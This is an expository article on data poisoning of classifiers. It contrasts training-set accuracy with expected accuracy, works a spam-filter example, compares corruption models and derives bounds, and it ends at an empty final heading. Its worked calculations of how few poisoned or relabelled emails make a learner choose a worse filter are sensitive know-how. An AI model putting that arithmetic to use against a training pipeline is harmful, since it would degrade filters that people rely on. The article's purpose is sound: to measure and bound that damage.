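# Training-set accuracy and expected accuracy of classifiers trained on poisoned data

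## What the two accuracies measure

A classifier is a program that sorts items into fixed categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. An item's category is its label. A learning algorithm derives the sorting rule from a training set, which is a collection of labelled items. Developers then usually check the rule on a test set, a separate labelled collection not used in training. In data poisoning, an adversary adds or alters training examples so that the algorithm learns a rule that suits the adversary.

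A classifier trained on poisoned data has two easily confused accuracies. Its training-set accuracy is the share of training examples, including poisoned ones, on which it agrees with the given label. Its expected accuracy, sometimes called generalisation or expected test accuracy, is the probability that it correctly labels a new example from the uncorrupted source, such as the next email to arrive. Anyone with the training data can find the training-set accuracy by counting, but can only estimate or bound the expected accuracy, because it concerns examples that nobody has collected yet.

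Spam filters were an early target of poisoning attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006 and the first on spam classification to 2008. The 2006 attack was against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammer groups that reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam" to shift what its filter learned. There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

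In work on poisoning, a learning method is "robust" if it withstands corrupted training data. Much of the literature uses the same word for resistance to evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to the trained classifier rather than the training set.

### Three error rates and two gaps

The simplest way to score a classifier is the 0-1 loss: an example costs 0 if the prediction matches the label and 1 if it does not. The average cost over a collection is the error, and accuracy is one minus the error. For a classifier h, three errors matter:

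- err(h, T), the error on the full training set T: the number of examples (x, y) in T with h(x) ≠ y, divided by the size of T. Poisoned examples count like any others.
- err(h, C), the same calculation on an uncorrupted sample C. Depending on what the adversary could do, C is either the honest part of T or the sample as it stood before the adversary touched it.
- err(h, D) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], the probability of a mistake on one fresh example (x, y) from the uncorrupted source D.

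Expected error is the standard target of learning theory. Servedio (2025) defines a classifier's error this way in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The model he surveys assumes that training examples come independently from the same source as the fresh ones. He illustrates the assumption with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah, and whose knowledge may be useless in a rain forest. Poisoning breaks the assumption because part of the training set no longer comes from D, although the fresh emails still do.

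The difference between expected error and training-set error splits into two parts:

err(h, D) − err(h, T) = [err(h, C) − err(h, T)] + [err(h, D) − err(h, C)]

The identity holds because err(h, C) cancels, but the two brackets have different causes. The errors in the first bracket are both counted over finite sets, and they differ only because of the poison. The second bracket is the sampling gap, which exists even without an adversary because C is a finite sample from D and may by chance contain too many or too few of the examples on which h errs. For a classifier fixed in advance, a larger honest sample tends to shrink the sampling gap, but it need not shrink the first bracket if η, the fraction of the training set that the adversary controls, stays the same. Either bracket can be positive or negative.

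*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) builds a training method on the same separation, treating corruption as an addition to statistical error. The method constructs a set of distributions around the corrupted training distribution, wide enough to contain the test distribution with high probability. The worst expected loss over that set is then an upper bound on the test loss. A set that allowed only for statistical error would not guarantee this bound on poisoned data.

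Different names help distinguish the quantities. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, models examples as coming from an oracle, a source that returns labelled examples on request. If the oracle is honest, the probability that h gets an example wrong is the *risk* of h. If the oracle may be faulty, the same formula gives only a *disagreement rate*, which is how often the prediction and the given label differ, regardless of which is wrong. For a finite set of examples, he adds the word "empirical". In these terms, err(h, D) is a risk, err(h, C) is an empirical risk, and err(h, T) is an empirical disagreement rate. Calling err(h, T) "training error" suggests that every disagreement is the classifier's fault, which is false when the label is wrong.

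The distinction matters more because learning algorithms cannot minimise risk directly. Most follow some version of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the candidate classifier with the fewest errors, or the lowest average loss, on the training set. Error on a large enough sample is meant to approximate expected error. With poisoned data, ERM has only the given labels, so it minimises the disagreement rate, though the goal is still low risk. In the noise models that Diochnos treats, the learner trains on examples from the faulty oracle but succeeds only if its risk is low on examples from the non-faulty one.

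### A thousand emails

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 1,000 emails, 900 clean and 100 poisoned. The poisoned emails are all lottery scams labelled "legitimate". Lottery scams make up 5% of the mail the company actually receives, so 45 of the 900 clean emails are also lottery scams, correctly labelled "spam".

Of two candidate filters, A labels every lottery scam legitimate and B labels every one spam. Both are right about all other mail. On the training set, A matches 955 of the 1,000 labels, because it agrees with the 100 poisoned labels and disagrees only with the 45 honest lottery labels. B matches all 900 honest labels and none of the poisoned ones.

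| Filter | Training-set accuracy (all 1,000) | Accuracy on the 900 honest emails | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.5% | 95% | 95% |
| B | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Filter A's training-set accuracy is 5.5 points higher than B's, so ERM returns A when choosing between the two. But B's expected accuracy is 5 points higher than A's, and B makes no mistakes on real mail. B's 10% training error comes entirely from mislabeled emails that it classifies correctly.

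The adversary's gap is half a point for A, which the poison makes look better than it is, and ten points for B, a perfect filter that the poison makes look worse. The sampling gap is zero for both, but only because the example puts exactly 5% of lottery scams into the honest sample. In a random draw of 900 emails, the number of lottery scams would vary around 45 with a standard deviation of about 6.5, so a sample with 36 of them would not be unusual. A would then score 96% on the honest emails and 96.4% on the full training set, while its expected accuracy remained 95%. The two gaps would add up, making A's error rate look like 3.6% when it is really 5%.

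The adversary added a hundred poisoned emails but needed only 46, less than 5% of the resulting training set, because A overtakes B as soon as the poisoned lottery scams outnumber the honest ones. An adversary who could relabel existing emails would need to change only 23, because each change removes an honest label and adds a false one. Relabeling 2.6% of the 900 emails would therefore make the filter get 5% of real mail wrong.

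Diochnos proves a general version of this arithmetic for classifiers that look only at how many ones a string of bits contains. ERM then takes the majority label for each possible count. If an adversary picks a group of counts with total probability at least ε and flips just over half the labels in that group, every classifier that ERM can return has a risk of at least ε. With long enough strings and a large enough sample, the adversary needs to flip little more than ε/2 of the labels in the training set.

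### When wrong labels leave the ranking alone

Wrong labels do not reverse a ranking merely by being numerous. Suppose that there is no adversary, and that each label in a two-class problem flips independently with probability η. A classifier with risk R disagrees with the given label in two cases. Either it errs and the label is honest, which happens with probability (1 − η)R, or it is right and the label has flipped, with probability η(1 − R). The sum is

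disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η)R.

As long as η is below one half, the expected disagreement rate rises with R, so the classifier with the lower risk also has the lower rate. If a tenth of the email labels were flipped at random, A would disagree with 14% of the labels in expectation and B with 10%. B has the lower rate even though the share of wrong labels is the same as the poisoned share in the example above. Diochnos credits this result to Angluin and Laird and treats it as the reason ERM can still learn under random label noise. The poison in the email example has a different effect because all of it falls on the one kind of mail where the two filters differ.

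The protection depends on having two classes and the same flip rate for all examples. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a counterexample with three classes. The true label is always 1, but the given label is 1 in 60% of cases, 2 in 35% and 3 in 5%. Two classifiers each predict 1 for 60% of the examples. For the rest, the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 3. Both have a true accuracy of 60%, but the first agrees with the given labels 50% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35) and the second only 38% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05), because the first classifier's errors match the given labels more often. Filter A gains its lead over B in the same way.

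Such reversals also appear in experiments. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compared two image classifiers on validation data, the labelled examples that developers set aside for choosing between models. The first classifier scored higher on the noisy validation labels (46.5% to 45.9%), but the second scored higher on the true labels (69.9% to 65.8%). A developer with only the noisy labels would have picked the worse model and underestimated the accuracy of both by at least 19 points.

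*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) is more hopeful, concluding that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for model selection. Its validation theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one noisy distribution, and it concerns accuracy on that distribution. Inferring accuracy on clean data requires a further assumption about how the noise behaves. The measured reversal is a reason for caution about that inference even without an adversary. With an adversary, the assumption has little justification, since the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt and which mistakes to reward.

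### Who needs which number

Anyone who deploys the filter, or whose mail passes through it, needs the expected accuracy. The engineer who runs the training also needs the training-set accuracy, because it shows whether the optimisation worked. ERM is supposed to find the candidate with the lowest training error, so if another candidate has a lower one, something is wrong in the code. An auditor of the data can also use training-set accuracy to look for poison, by checking where a filter trusted on other grounds disagrees with a tight cluster of labels, as B does with the 100 poisoned emails.

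People confuse the two accuracies partly out of habit. With plenty of honest data and a fairly simple classifier, the two are close, so using training-set accuracy as a rough guide does little harm. The standard precaution, a held-out test set, does not help here if it comes from the same poisoned pool. Suppose the company sets aside 200 of its 1,000 emails at random before training. About 20 of them will be poison, and A will again score around 95.5% and B around 90%. Holding data out guards against a classifier that has merely memorised its training examples, but it does not remove the wrong labels from the test set.

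Vassilev and colleagues observe that attacks which degrade a model indiscriminately are usually detectable from standard metrics such as accuracy, because the drop is large. This holds when the damage is broad and accuracy is measured on clean data. Filter A's damage, however, is confined to a twentieth of the mail, and A scores higher than the other filter on the poisoned data. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a curated collection of attacks and normal content that a new classifier must label accurately before launch. If the collection included lottery scams, A would mislabel all of them. But such a set estimates expected accuracy only as well as its mix of items matches real mail, and it cannot reveal failures on kinds of spam that the curators left out.

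Readers can also confuse the two accuracies in a guarantee, where the mistake matters more because they will trust whatever they think has been proved. Suppose a filter is guaranteed to reach at least 95% accuracy on its training set whatever the adversary does. Filter A meets that guarantee in this instance, yet it lets every lottery scam through. Conversely, B's 90% accuracy on the training set is compatible with a guarantee of at least 99% expected accuracy, so the 90% figure doesn't show that such a guarantee has been broken.

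Some guarantees concern neither training-set accuracy nor expected accuracy. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) studies certificates, which are computed guarantees that hold for every attack within a stated budget. For attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy, it measures the damage on a chosen dataset, for instance as the number of errors on a particular test set. A bound on this damage has an advantage over a bound on training-set accuracy because poisoned training examples don't count toward the score. But it still covers only a fixed set of examples. Applying it to next month's mail requires knowing that those examples are clean and representative, and then allowing for the difference between accuracy on a sample and expected accuracy.

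## Stating what the adversary could have done

Inferring a classifier's accuracy on new data from its training-set accuracy requires an assumption about the corruption, because the same score supports different conclusions under different assumptions. Suppose a spam filter agrees with 95% of the labels on 1,000 emails, 5% of which are corrupt. If a faulty tool flipped each label independently with probability 5%, a perfect filter would also score about 95%, so the score is no evidence of errors on real mail. If an adversary instead saw the clean sample and overwrote 50 emails of its choice, the filter could be wrong on 100 of the original 1,000: 50 that are still in the training set and 50 that the adversary replaced.

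A corruption model states such an assumption precisely. Five models recur throughout the literature.

| Model | What the adversary sees | What it may change | A pipeline it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Nothing, since there is no adversary | Each label flips with the same probability η | Tired annotators, or a labelling tool with a random fault |
| Malicious label noise | The examples so far | The labels of a randomly chosen share η | Labelling jobs that go at random to annotators, some of them hostile |
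| Poisoning by addition (malicious noise) | The examples so far, or in a stronger version all of them | It inserts whole examples, but cannot choose which honest ones are lost | Open user submissions |
| Poisoning by replacement (nasty noise) | The entire clean sample | Any share η of the examples, both item and label | A compromised data store |
| Agnostic noise | The source, but not the sample | Labels only, on any part of the source with total probability η | An automatic labelling rule with a systematic mistake |

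### Who picks the examples

Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by who picks the examples to be tampered with. Under noise, a random process decides for each new example whether anyone may tamper with it. In a poisoning attack, the adversary has a budget and chooses which examples to tamper with.

This difference can matter more than whether labels are flipped maliciously or at random. Under malicious label noise, each example is selected independently with probability η, which is below one half, and the adversary then decides whether to flip its label. At the same η, this yields no more wrong labels than random flips, because the adversary can only flip a selected label or leave it correct. Leaving a label correct instead of flipping it removes one training error from the true classifier and at most one from any other, so if the true classifier would have had the fewest errors under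 random flips, it still does. Diochnos credits Sloan with the resulting theorem that if the set of candidates is finite and contains the true classifier, the sample size that suffices for ERM under random flips also suffices under malicious label noise. An adversary who chooses which examples to relabel can do far more damage, like the one who needed to relabel only 23 lottery emails.

Few annotation pipelines produce truly random label flips. Some items are harder to label than others, so Massart noise gives each item its own flip probability below a common ceiling. Class-conditional noise gives each class its own rate. Diochnos warns that crowdsourcing and automatic labelling rules can produce labels that are systematically biased as well as noisy.

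In poisoning by addition, the adversary controls items as well as labels. Leslie Valiant introduced the standard version, malicious noise, in 1985, though according to Servedio, Valiant's algorithms could handle only low rates of it. Kearns and Li established many of its basic properties in 1993. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it step by step. The source first produces an honest example. With probability η, the adversary then replaces it with any item and any label, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. Otherwise, the learner receives the honest example unchanged.

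A coin flip determines which honest examples the adversary replaces, so the remaining honest examples are still a random sample from the source. The effect is roughly the same as adding poison to a smaller honest sample. Open submissions work this way, since a spammer can send in false "not spam" reports but cannot delete other people's reports.

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise in 2002. In this model, the adversary sees the whole clean sample, chooses which examples to overwrite, and replaces them with whatever it likes. Someone with write access to a company's data store could do this. Because the adversary chooses which examples to overwrite, the remaining clean examples may no longer be a random sample. For example, if 50 of 1,000 clean emails are lottery scams, an adversary who can overwrite 5% of the sample can replace all 50.

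Agnostic noise comes from a model in which the learner receives independent examples from an arbitrary distribution over items and labels. As Servedio explains, the goal is to predict almost as well as the best classifier in some comparison class, with error measured on that same distribution, including its wrong labels. An agnostic guarantee therefore concerns the disagreement rate. If an automatic rule labels every lottery scam legitimate and everything else correctly, filter A satisfies such a guarantee perfectly.

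Someone who cannot tell which model applies can assume replacement. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) describes nasty noise as a generalisation of both malicious noise and adversarial label noise, so a guarantee against replacement also covers those two at the same η. If the adversary could only add examples, however, assuming replacement gives a weaker conclusion than assuming addition.

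### How much the adversary sees

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) compares an oblivious adversary, who corrupts the source before anyone draws a sample, with an adaptive one, who sees the sample before corrupting it. For some algorithms the difference is large. Suppose an algorithm's output depends on whether the number of ones in a sample of random bits is a multiple of 100. An adaptive adversary can control the output with fewer than 100 changes, while an oblivious one has almost no influence on it when the sample is large.

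For poisoning by addition, a developer can provably remove the adversary's advantage from seeing the sample by collecting more data than the algorithm needs and training on a random part of it. Algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data, known as statistical query algorithms, do not need this precaution under any of the standard poisoning models. Blanc and Valiant later proved a similar equivalence for replacement, again with subsampling. These results do not cover a developer who trains another kind of algorithm on all the stored data, and that developer should assume that the adversary saw the sample.

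### Two ways to state the budget

Some papers state the adversary's budget as a share η of the whole training set, and others as a share ε of the honest examples. (This ε is a budget, not the bound on risk for which learning theory uses the same letter.) A training set of N examples contains ηN poisoned and (1 − η)N honest ones, so

ε = η/(1 − η), and in reverse η = ε/(1 + ε).

If 50 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, η, the share of the total, is 5%, and ε, the ratio to the honest examples, is 50/950, or 5.26%. Blanc and colleagues' 2021 definition of addition uses the same conversion: an adversary with share η may add nη/(1 − η) points, rounded down, to n honest ones. The difference between η and ε grows with the budget. When η is 20%, ε is 25%, and when η is 50%, ε is 100%.

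Even at 5%, the small difference between the two definitions of the budget can decide whether a claim is true. With 900 honest emails, the adversary in the lottery example needs 46 poisoned ones to put filter A ahead. A budget of 5% of the honest count allows only 45, while 5% of the total, including the poisoned emails, allows 47.

When the adversary replaces examples, the training set stays the same size, so η is a fraction of both the original sample and the corrupted one. The conversion then relates the replaced examples to the unmodified ones.

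It also matters whether η caps the number of corrupted examples or is only a probability. Under malicious noise with η = 5%, the number of corrupted examples among 1,000 averages 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, so 60 would not be unusual. Nasty noise has two versions, one where this number is random and one where it is fixed. A claim about one training set needs a cap, and if η is a probability, the cap should exceed the average, for instance 64 examples (two standard deviations above it).

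### Whether replacement is harder than addition

An adversary who can replace examples is at least as hard to learn against as one who can only add them. According to the 2026 paper by Blanc and colleagues, whether learning against replacement is much harder depends on the learner.

With unlimited computing time, the choice of adversary model makes little difference. Under either model, a learner that searches all candidate classifiers for the one that agrees best with the training set learns any learnable class to an error proportional to η, though the constants differ.

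For efficient (polynomial-time) algorithms, how addition compares with replacement depends on whether the algorithm must work for every source of examples or only for one. If an efficient algorithm works for every source and reaches error e under addition, some efficient algorithm reaches about e(1 − η) + η under replacement at the same η, give or take 1%. With η = 5%, an error of 6% under addition becomes about 10.8% under replacement.

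The proof treats replacement as removal followed by addition. Removing honest examples amounts to changing the source, and the algorithm already works for every source. Its classifier may be wrong on everything the adversary removed, which accounts for the extra η. For this conversion, the proof uses a much larger sample, whose size grows with the fourth power of the original sample size.

For algorithms that need to work for only one known source, the gap can be arbitrarily large, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography relies on their existence. For any factor r, the paper constructs a problem that an efficient algorithm can learn under addition at some rate η, but for which no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under replacement at rate η/r.

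The construction hides an encoded key in the labels of one group of examples, and all other labels look random without the key. An adversary who can only add examples can contradict a bit of the code, but the learner then sees both values and can disregard that bit. An adversary who can replace examples can reverse the bit undetected. Because the codes contain few ones, this adversary can turn them all into zeros, which leaves the learner with no information about the key. The result shows that a general equivalence is impossible, but the paper calls this class of problems artificial, so the result is little evidence about spam filters.

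A third result, closer to practice, concerns algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that their output stays the same if someone adds the same item twice, once with each label. If such an algorithm tolerates addition at rate η, then an efficient algorithm tolerates replacement at rate cη, for any constant c below one half. This works because two additions can have the same effect as one replacement. The first adds a copy of the honest example with the opposite label, which cancels it, and the second adds the new example. Under the same cryptographic assumption, the factor of one half cannot be improved in general.

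ERM with the 0-1 loss ignores pairs of contradictory examples, because every classifier makes exactly one error on each pair. The lottery attack on it shows the same two-to-one ratio, since the adversary must either add 46 emails or relabel 23. When classifiers are compared by counting errors, a replacement budget can therefore be treated as equivalent to an addition budget about twice its size. This rule is for comparing adversaries and does not bound the error of a filter that has already been trained.

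### Where η comes from

If labels are flipped at random, the flip rate η can be estimated from the data. A classifier's expected disagreement rate rises with its risk, from a minimum of η at zero risk. The lowest disagreement rate among the candidates therefore estimates η, provided that the candidates include the true classifier and the sample is large enough. With 1,000 candidate filters, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expectation) implies that about 53,000 emails are enough to estimate η to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

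Many theorems about ERM need only some upper bound on η below one half, which takes less data. Diochnos presents a procedure from Angluin and Laird, for K candidates and an allowed failure probability δ:

1. In round r, guess the upper bound 1/2 − 2^−(r+1). The guesses are 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on.
2. Draw a fresh sample of at least 2^(2r+3) · ln(2^(r+1) · K/δ) examples.
3. Find the lowest disagreement rate that any candidate has on this sample.
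4. If that rate is below the guess minus 2^−(r+2), stop and return the guess. Otherwise go to the next round.

The samples are large enough that, with probability above 1 − δ, every measured rate is within 2^−(r+2) of its expected value. When this holds, a guess below η cannot pass the test, because every candidate has an expected rate of at least η.

With 1,000 filters and δ = 5%, the first round uses 362 emails and ends the search if some filter disagrees with fewer than 12.5% of the labels. If η is 5%, the search very probably stops within two rounds and returns 25% or 37.5%. Either value is a poor estimate of η, but it rules out labels that are close to coin flips. If the true classifier is not among the candidates, the lowest expected disagreement rate is above η, so the search errs toward overestimating η, which is the safer direction.

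An adversary can make the same calculation underestimate η, which is the unsafe direction. In the original lottery example, the lowest disagreement rate is filter A's 4.5%, although η is 10%. An adversary can also add examples whose labels every candidate agrees with, which do not raise the disagreement rate.

A better estimator would not solve the problem, because different attacks can produce the same training set. The 1,000 emails include 145 about lotteries, 100 labeled "legitimate" and 45 labeled "spam". An adversary may have added the 100, so that η is 10%. The data fit equally well if people want these emails and an adversary added the 45, so that η is 4.5%. Diochnos uses this kind of ambiguity, under the name "method of induced distributions", to prove that no algorithm can learn accurately once malicious noise passes a certain rate.

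Under adversarial corruption, η generally has to come from outside the training data, for example from records of where each example came from. If the logs show that 950 of 1,000 emails came from verified staff and the other 50 from an open web form, η is at most 5%, provided that the staff were honest and nobody altered the stored emails afterwards.

Another source is an audit, in which reviewers check a random sample by hand. If they find no poison among 300 examples from a large training set, they can say with 95% confidence that η is below 1%, because if η were 1% or more, the sample would have included a poisoned example with probability above 95%. But this covers only poison that reviewers can recognise, and they would probably miss a correctly labelled email that an adversary planted to mislead the algorithm.

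The final claim is therefore conditional, such as "if the adversary replaced at most 5% of the training set, the filter's expected accuracy is at least 88%." If η comes from an audit, the audit's chance of error is added to the chance that the bound on the sampling gap fails. An audit at 95% confidence and a bound at 99% confidence together support a claim at 94% confidence. Where the evidence about η is weak, the developer can leave it as a variable and report the largest value for which the conclusion holds.

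## From the poisoned set to an uncorrupted sample

Given a value for η, a developer can count mistakes to convert accuracy on the poisoned training set into a range for accuracy on an uncorrupted sample. This requires a limit on how many examples the adversary controls, but no assumptions about the learning algorithm or the adversary's aims. To draw a conclusion about expected accuracy, the developer must also allow for the sampling gap.

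### When the adversary adds examples

Take a training set of N examples, ηN of them poisoned, and a classifier with error e on the whole set. The classifier disagrees with eN of the given labels. If p of those disagreements fall on poisoned examples, the rest fall on honest ones, so

error on the honest examples = (eN − p) / ((1 − η)N).

Nobody knows p, but it cannot be below 0 or above ηN. Putting in these two extremes gives

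(e − η)/(1 − η) ≤ error on the honest examples ≤ e/(1 − η).

An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so a limit that falls outside this range is cut off at 0 or 1.

For example, suppose a filter has 97% training-set accuracy on 10,000 emails, 500 of which an adversary added, so it disagrees with 300 labels. In the worst case, it agrees with all 500 poisoned labels and makes all 300 mistakes on the 9,500 honest emails, for an error of 3.16% and an accuracy of 96.84%. In the best case, all 300 disagreements are with poisoned labels and the filter is right about every honest email. The formula for the lower limit on the error gives −2.1% here, which is cut off at 0. With 92% training-set accuracy, there would be 800 disagreements. At most 500 of them could be with poisoned labels, so the filter would be wrong on at least 300 honest emails, and its accuracy on the honest emails would be between 91.58%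 and 96.84%.

In the lottery example, filter A agrees with all 100 poisoned labels, so its honest error is the largest possible given its training error of 4.5%, which is 4.5%/0.9 = 5%. Filter B disagrees with all 100, so its honest error is the smallest possible given its training error of 10%, which is 0. Someone who knew only the training errors and η could guarantee 95% accuracy on the honest emails for A but only 88.9% for B. The guarantee is correct for both filters, but it is higher for the worse one because it increases with training-set accuracy.

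If η is only an upper bound on the poisoned share, the limits still hold, because a smaller share gives a narrower range within them. If the budget is stated as ε, the ratio of poisoned to honest examples, the upper limit becomes e(1 + ε).

### When the adversary replaces examples

Under replacement, the uncorrupted sample is the original one, including the examples that the adversary overwrote. It has the same size as the training set, and the two differ in ηN places. At each of those places, the classifier may be right about one version and wrong about the other, which changes the count of mistakes by at most one. The two counts therefore differ by at most ηN, and

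e − η ≤ error on the original sample ≤ e + η,

again cut off at 0 and 1.

If the adversary overwrote 500 of the 10,000 emails, the filter with 97% training-set accuracy could be wrong on 800 of the originals. This happens if all 300 of its training-set mistakes are on emails the adversary left alone and it also misclassifies all 500 emails the adversary replaced. The guaranteed accuracy on the originals is therefore 92%, nearly five points lower than when the adversary only adds emails.

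| Case | Mistakes on the 9,500 honest emails | Disagreements with the 500 poisoned labels | Mistakes on the 500 removed emails | Accuracy on the uncorrupted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, worst | 300 | 0 | none removed | 96.84% |
| Addition, best | 0 | 300 | none removed | 100% |
| Replacement, worst | 300 | 0 | 500 | 92% |
| Replacement, best | 0 | 300 | 0 | 100% |

Replacement requires a larger allowance than addition because it can remove mistakes from the training set. An adversary who only adds examples may cause the filter to misjudge honest emails, but those emails stay in the training set, where each mistake lowers the score. The added examples only dilute these mistakes, so the gap between e/(1 − η) and e is eη/(1 − η), which approaches zero as e does. Under replacement, the adversary may have deleted the emails that the filter gets wrong, so the allowance stays at η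 however high the score is.

The adversary in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* can pick out the filter's mistakes before the learner trains it, because the adversary knows the correct labelling rule, the source of the examples and the learning algorithm. It can run the algorithm itself on different corrupted sets and see which emails the resulting filters get wrong.

The limit for addition remains true of the emails that survive replacement: the filter is right about at least 96.84% of the 9,500 that the adversary left alone. But the adversary chose which emails would survive, so they may not represent real mail. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, gets from the surviving examples back to the original sample with a weighted average. The survivors make up a share 1 − η of the original sample and the removed examples a share η, and the error on the removed ones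 is at most 1, so

error on the original sample ≤ (1 − η) × (error on the surviving examples) + η.

With an error of 3.16% on the survivors, this gives 3% + 5% = 8%, the same limit as before.

The weighted average gives a more precise result if the developer later finds out which emails are poisoned. Suppose the developer uses logs to identify the 500, and only 95 of the filter's 300 disagreements are with honest labels. If the adversary added the 500, the developer could leave them out and would find an honest error of exactly 1%. If the adversary overwrote 500 originals, the honest error could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%, and the developer would need a backup of the lost emails to find the exact figure.

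A developer without good evidence about η can use the limits to calculate the largest η at which a conclusion still holds. With 97% training-set accuracy, a claim of at least 90% accuracy on the uncorrupted sample holds under replacement as long as η is at most 7%. Under addition, it holds up to η = 70%, because even if 7,000 of the 10,000 emails were poison, the 300 mistakes could be at most a tenth of the 3,000 honest ones. This limit applies only to the honest emails in the set, and 3,000 of them are weaker evidence about future mail than 9,500 would be.

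All these limits hold because one example can add at most one mistake. The same step works for an average loss only if the loss of a single example has a cap.

### What ERM guarantees before training

The limits so far start from a measured training error. For ERM, a developer can bound that error before training, provided that the class of candidates contains a perfect classifier:

1. The perfect classifier is right about every honest example, so it can disagree only with poisoned labels, of which there are at most ηN.
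2. ERM returns a candidate with the fewest disagreements. That candidate may be a different one, but it has no more disagreements than the perfect classifier, so e ≤ η.
3. Putting e = η into the upper limits gives an honest error of at most η/(1 − η) under addition, and an error on the original sample of at most 2η under replacement.

With η = 5%, the guarantees are 5.26% for addition and 10% for replacement. The replacement bound counts η twice, once for the mistakes that ERM's choice may make on surviving examples and once for those it may make on the removed ones. Blanc treats both bounds as well known, crediting the addition bound to Kearns and Li and the replacement bound to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz's *PAC learning with nasty noise* (2002), which introduced the model. Blanc also shows that algorithms that randomise their predictions can do better.

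The lottery attacks cause almost as many mistakes as these guarantees allow. If an adversary adds 46 poisoned emails to 900 clean ones, ERM chooses filter A, and η/(1 − η) = 46/900. If the adversary instead relabels 23 of the 900, ERM still chooses filter A, and 2η = 46/900. In both cases the guarantee allows up to 46 mistakes on the 900 clean emails, and filter A makes 45.

After training, the measured error usually gives a tighter bound than the advance guarantee. In the 10,000-email case, ERM would guarantee an error of at most 5% on the training set, but the filter's actual training error is 3%. Using the measured error lowers the bound on error on the uncorrupted sample from 5.26% to 3.16% under addition and from 10% to 8% under replacement.

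In practice, the candidate class may not contain a perfect classifier. If the best candidate has error b on the uncorrupted sample, its training error is at most (1 − η)b + η under addition and b + η under replacement. The classifier ERM chooses has no higher training error, so by the same steps its error on the uncorrupted sample is at most b + η/(1 − η) under addition and b + 2η under replacement. If the best filter misclassifies 1% of the uncorrupted mail and η = 5%, these bounds are 6.26% and 11%.

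In practice, an algorithm may fail to find the candidate with the fewest disagreements. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proved that this search is NP-hard even for some very simple rules, which means that no known algorithm is both fast and always successful. These rules label an item positive when it has every feature on a list, which the algorithm must choose. The proof, which Diochnos reproduces, shows that a fast way to choose the list would also give a fast way to solve vertex cover, a standard hard problem that asks for a small set of points in a network that touches every link.

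If an algorithm ends with a training error up to τ above the minimum, the guarantees for a class with a perfect classifier become (η + τ)/(1 − η) and 2η + τ. The value of τ is usually unknown, but a developer who has the trained classifier does not need it, because the counting limits use that classifier's actual training error, whether or not a better candidate exists.

### Random label flips

If a random fault flipped the labels, the worst case is far too pessimistic, because a random fault does not seek out the examples on which the classifier errs. With two classes and the same flip rate η for every label, the earlier formula for the disagreement rate applies instead. Restated for agreement with the given labels of fresh examples, it is

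expected agreement = η + (1 − 2η) × accuracy.

Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (agreement − η)/(1 − 2η).

Thus 74% agreement at a 20% flip rate means an accuracy of (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60 = 90%. The formula gives expected accuracy directly, without an uncorrupted sample, but an agreement rate measured on a finite number of examples is only an estimate.

The same two numbers support much weaker conclusions if the corruption was not random. Under malicious label noise, chance selects a fifth of the examples and an adversary decides which of those labels to flip. The unselected examples are still a random sample, and the addition limit guarantees only 67.5% accuracy on them. If the adversary could choose which fifth to overwrite, the guaranteed accuracy on the original sample falls to 54%. Assuming random flips gives a figure 36 points higher than that, and the agreement rate cannot be used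 to check the assumption.

The estimate also depends heavily on the flip rate η. If the flip rate is 15% rather than 20%, the same 74% agreement means an accuracy of 84.3%, and if it is 25%, an accuracy of 98%. Any error in the agreement rate is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2η) in the accuracy estimate, which is 1.7 at a 20% flip rate and 10 at 45%.

The formula generally fails on the training examples. Its derivation multiplies the probability that a label is flipped by the probability that the classifier makes a mistake, which is valid only if the two events are independent. They are independent on fresh examples, because the classifier was not trained on their labels. But training fits the classifier to the given labels, including the flipped ones, so the classifier is more likely to be wrong where the label is wrong.

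The resulting error may not look suspicious. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 training labels have been flipped, and that a classifier predicts 7,000 of the 8,000 intact labels and 800 of the 2,000 flipped ones. It agrees with 78% of the training labels, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 96.7%. Its real accuracy on these examples is 82%, because it is also correct on the 1,200 examples whose flipped labels it did not learn. The formula assumes that the classifier errs equally often on examples with intact and flipped labels, but here it errs on 12.5% of the former and 40% of the latter.

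The discrepancy is small when there are few candidates and many examples, because a small class has little room to fit individual flips. For 1,000 candidate filters, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 23,500 emails are enough for every measured agreement rate to be within 1.5 percentage points of its expected value, with 95% confidence. At a 20% flip rate, the formula is then accurate to within 2.5 points even on the training set. A developer without such a bound can apply the formula to held-out examples with the same kind of random flips, as long as those examples were not used to train or choose the model.

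### When 100% training-set accuracy is a warning

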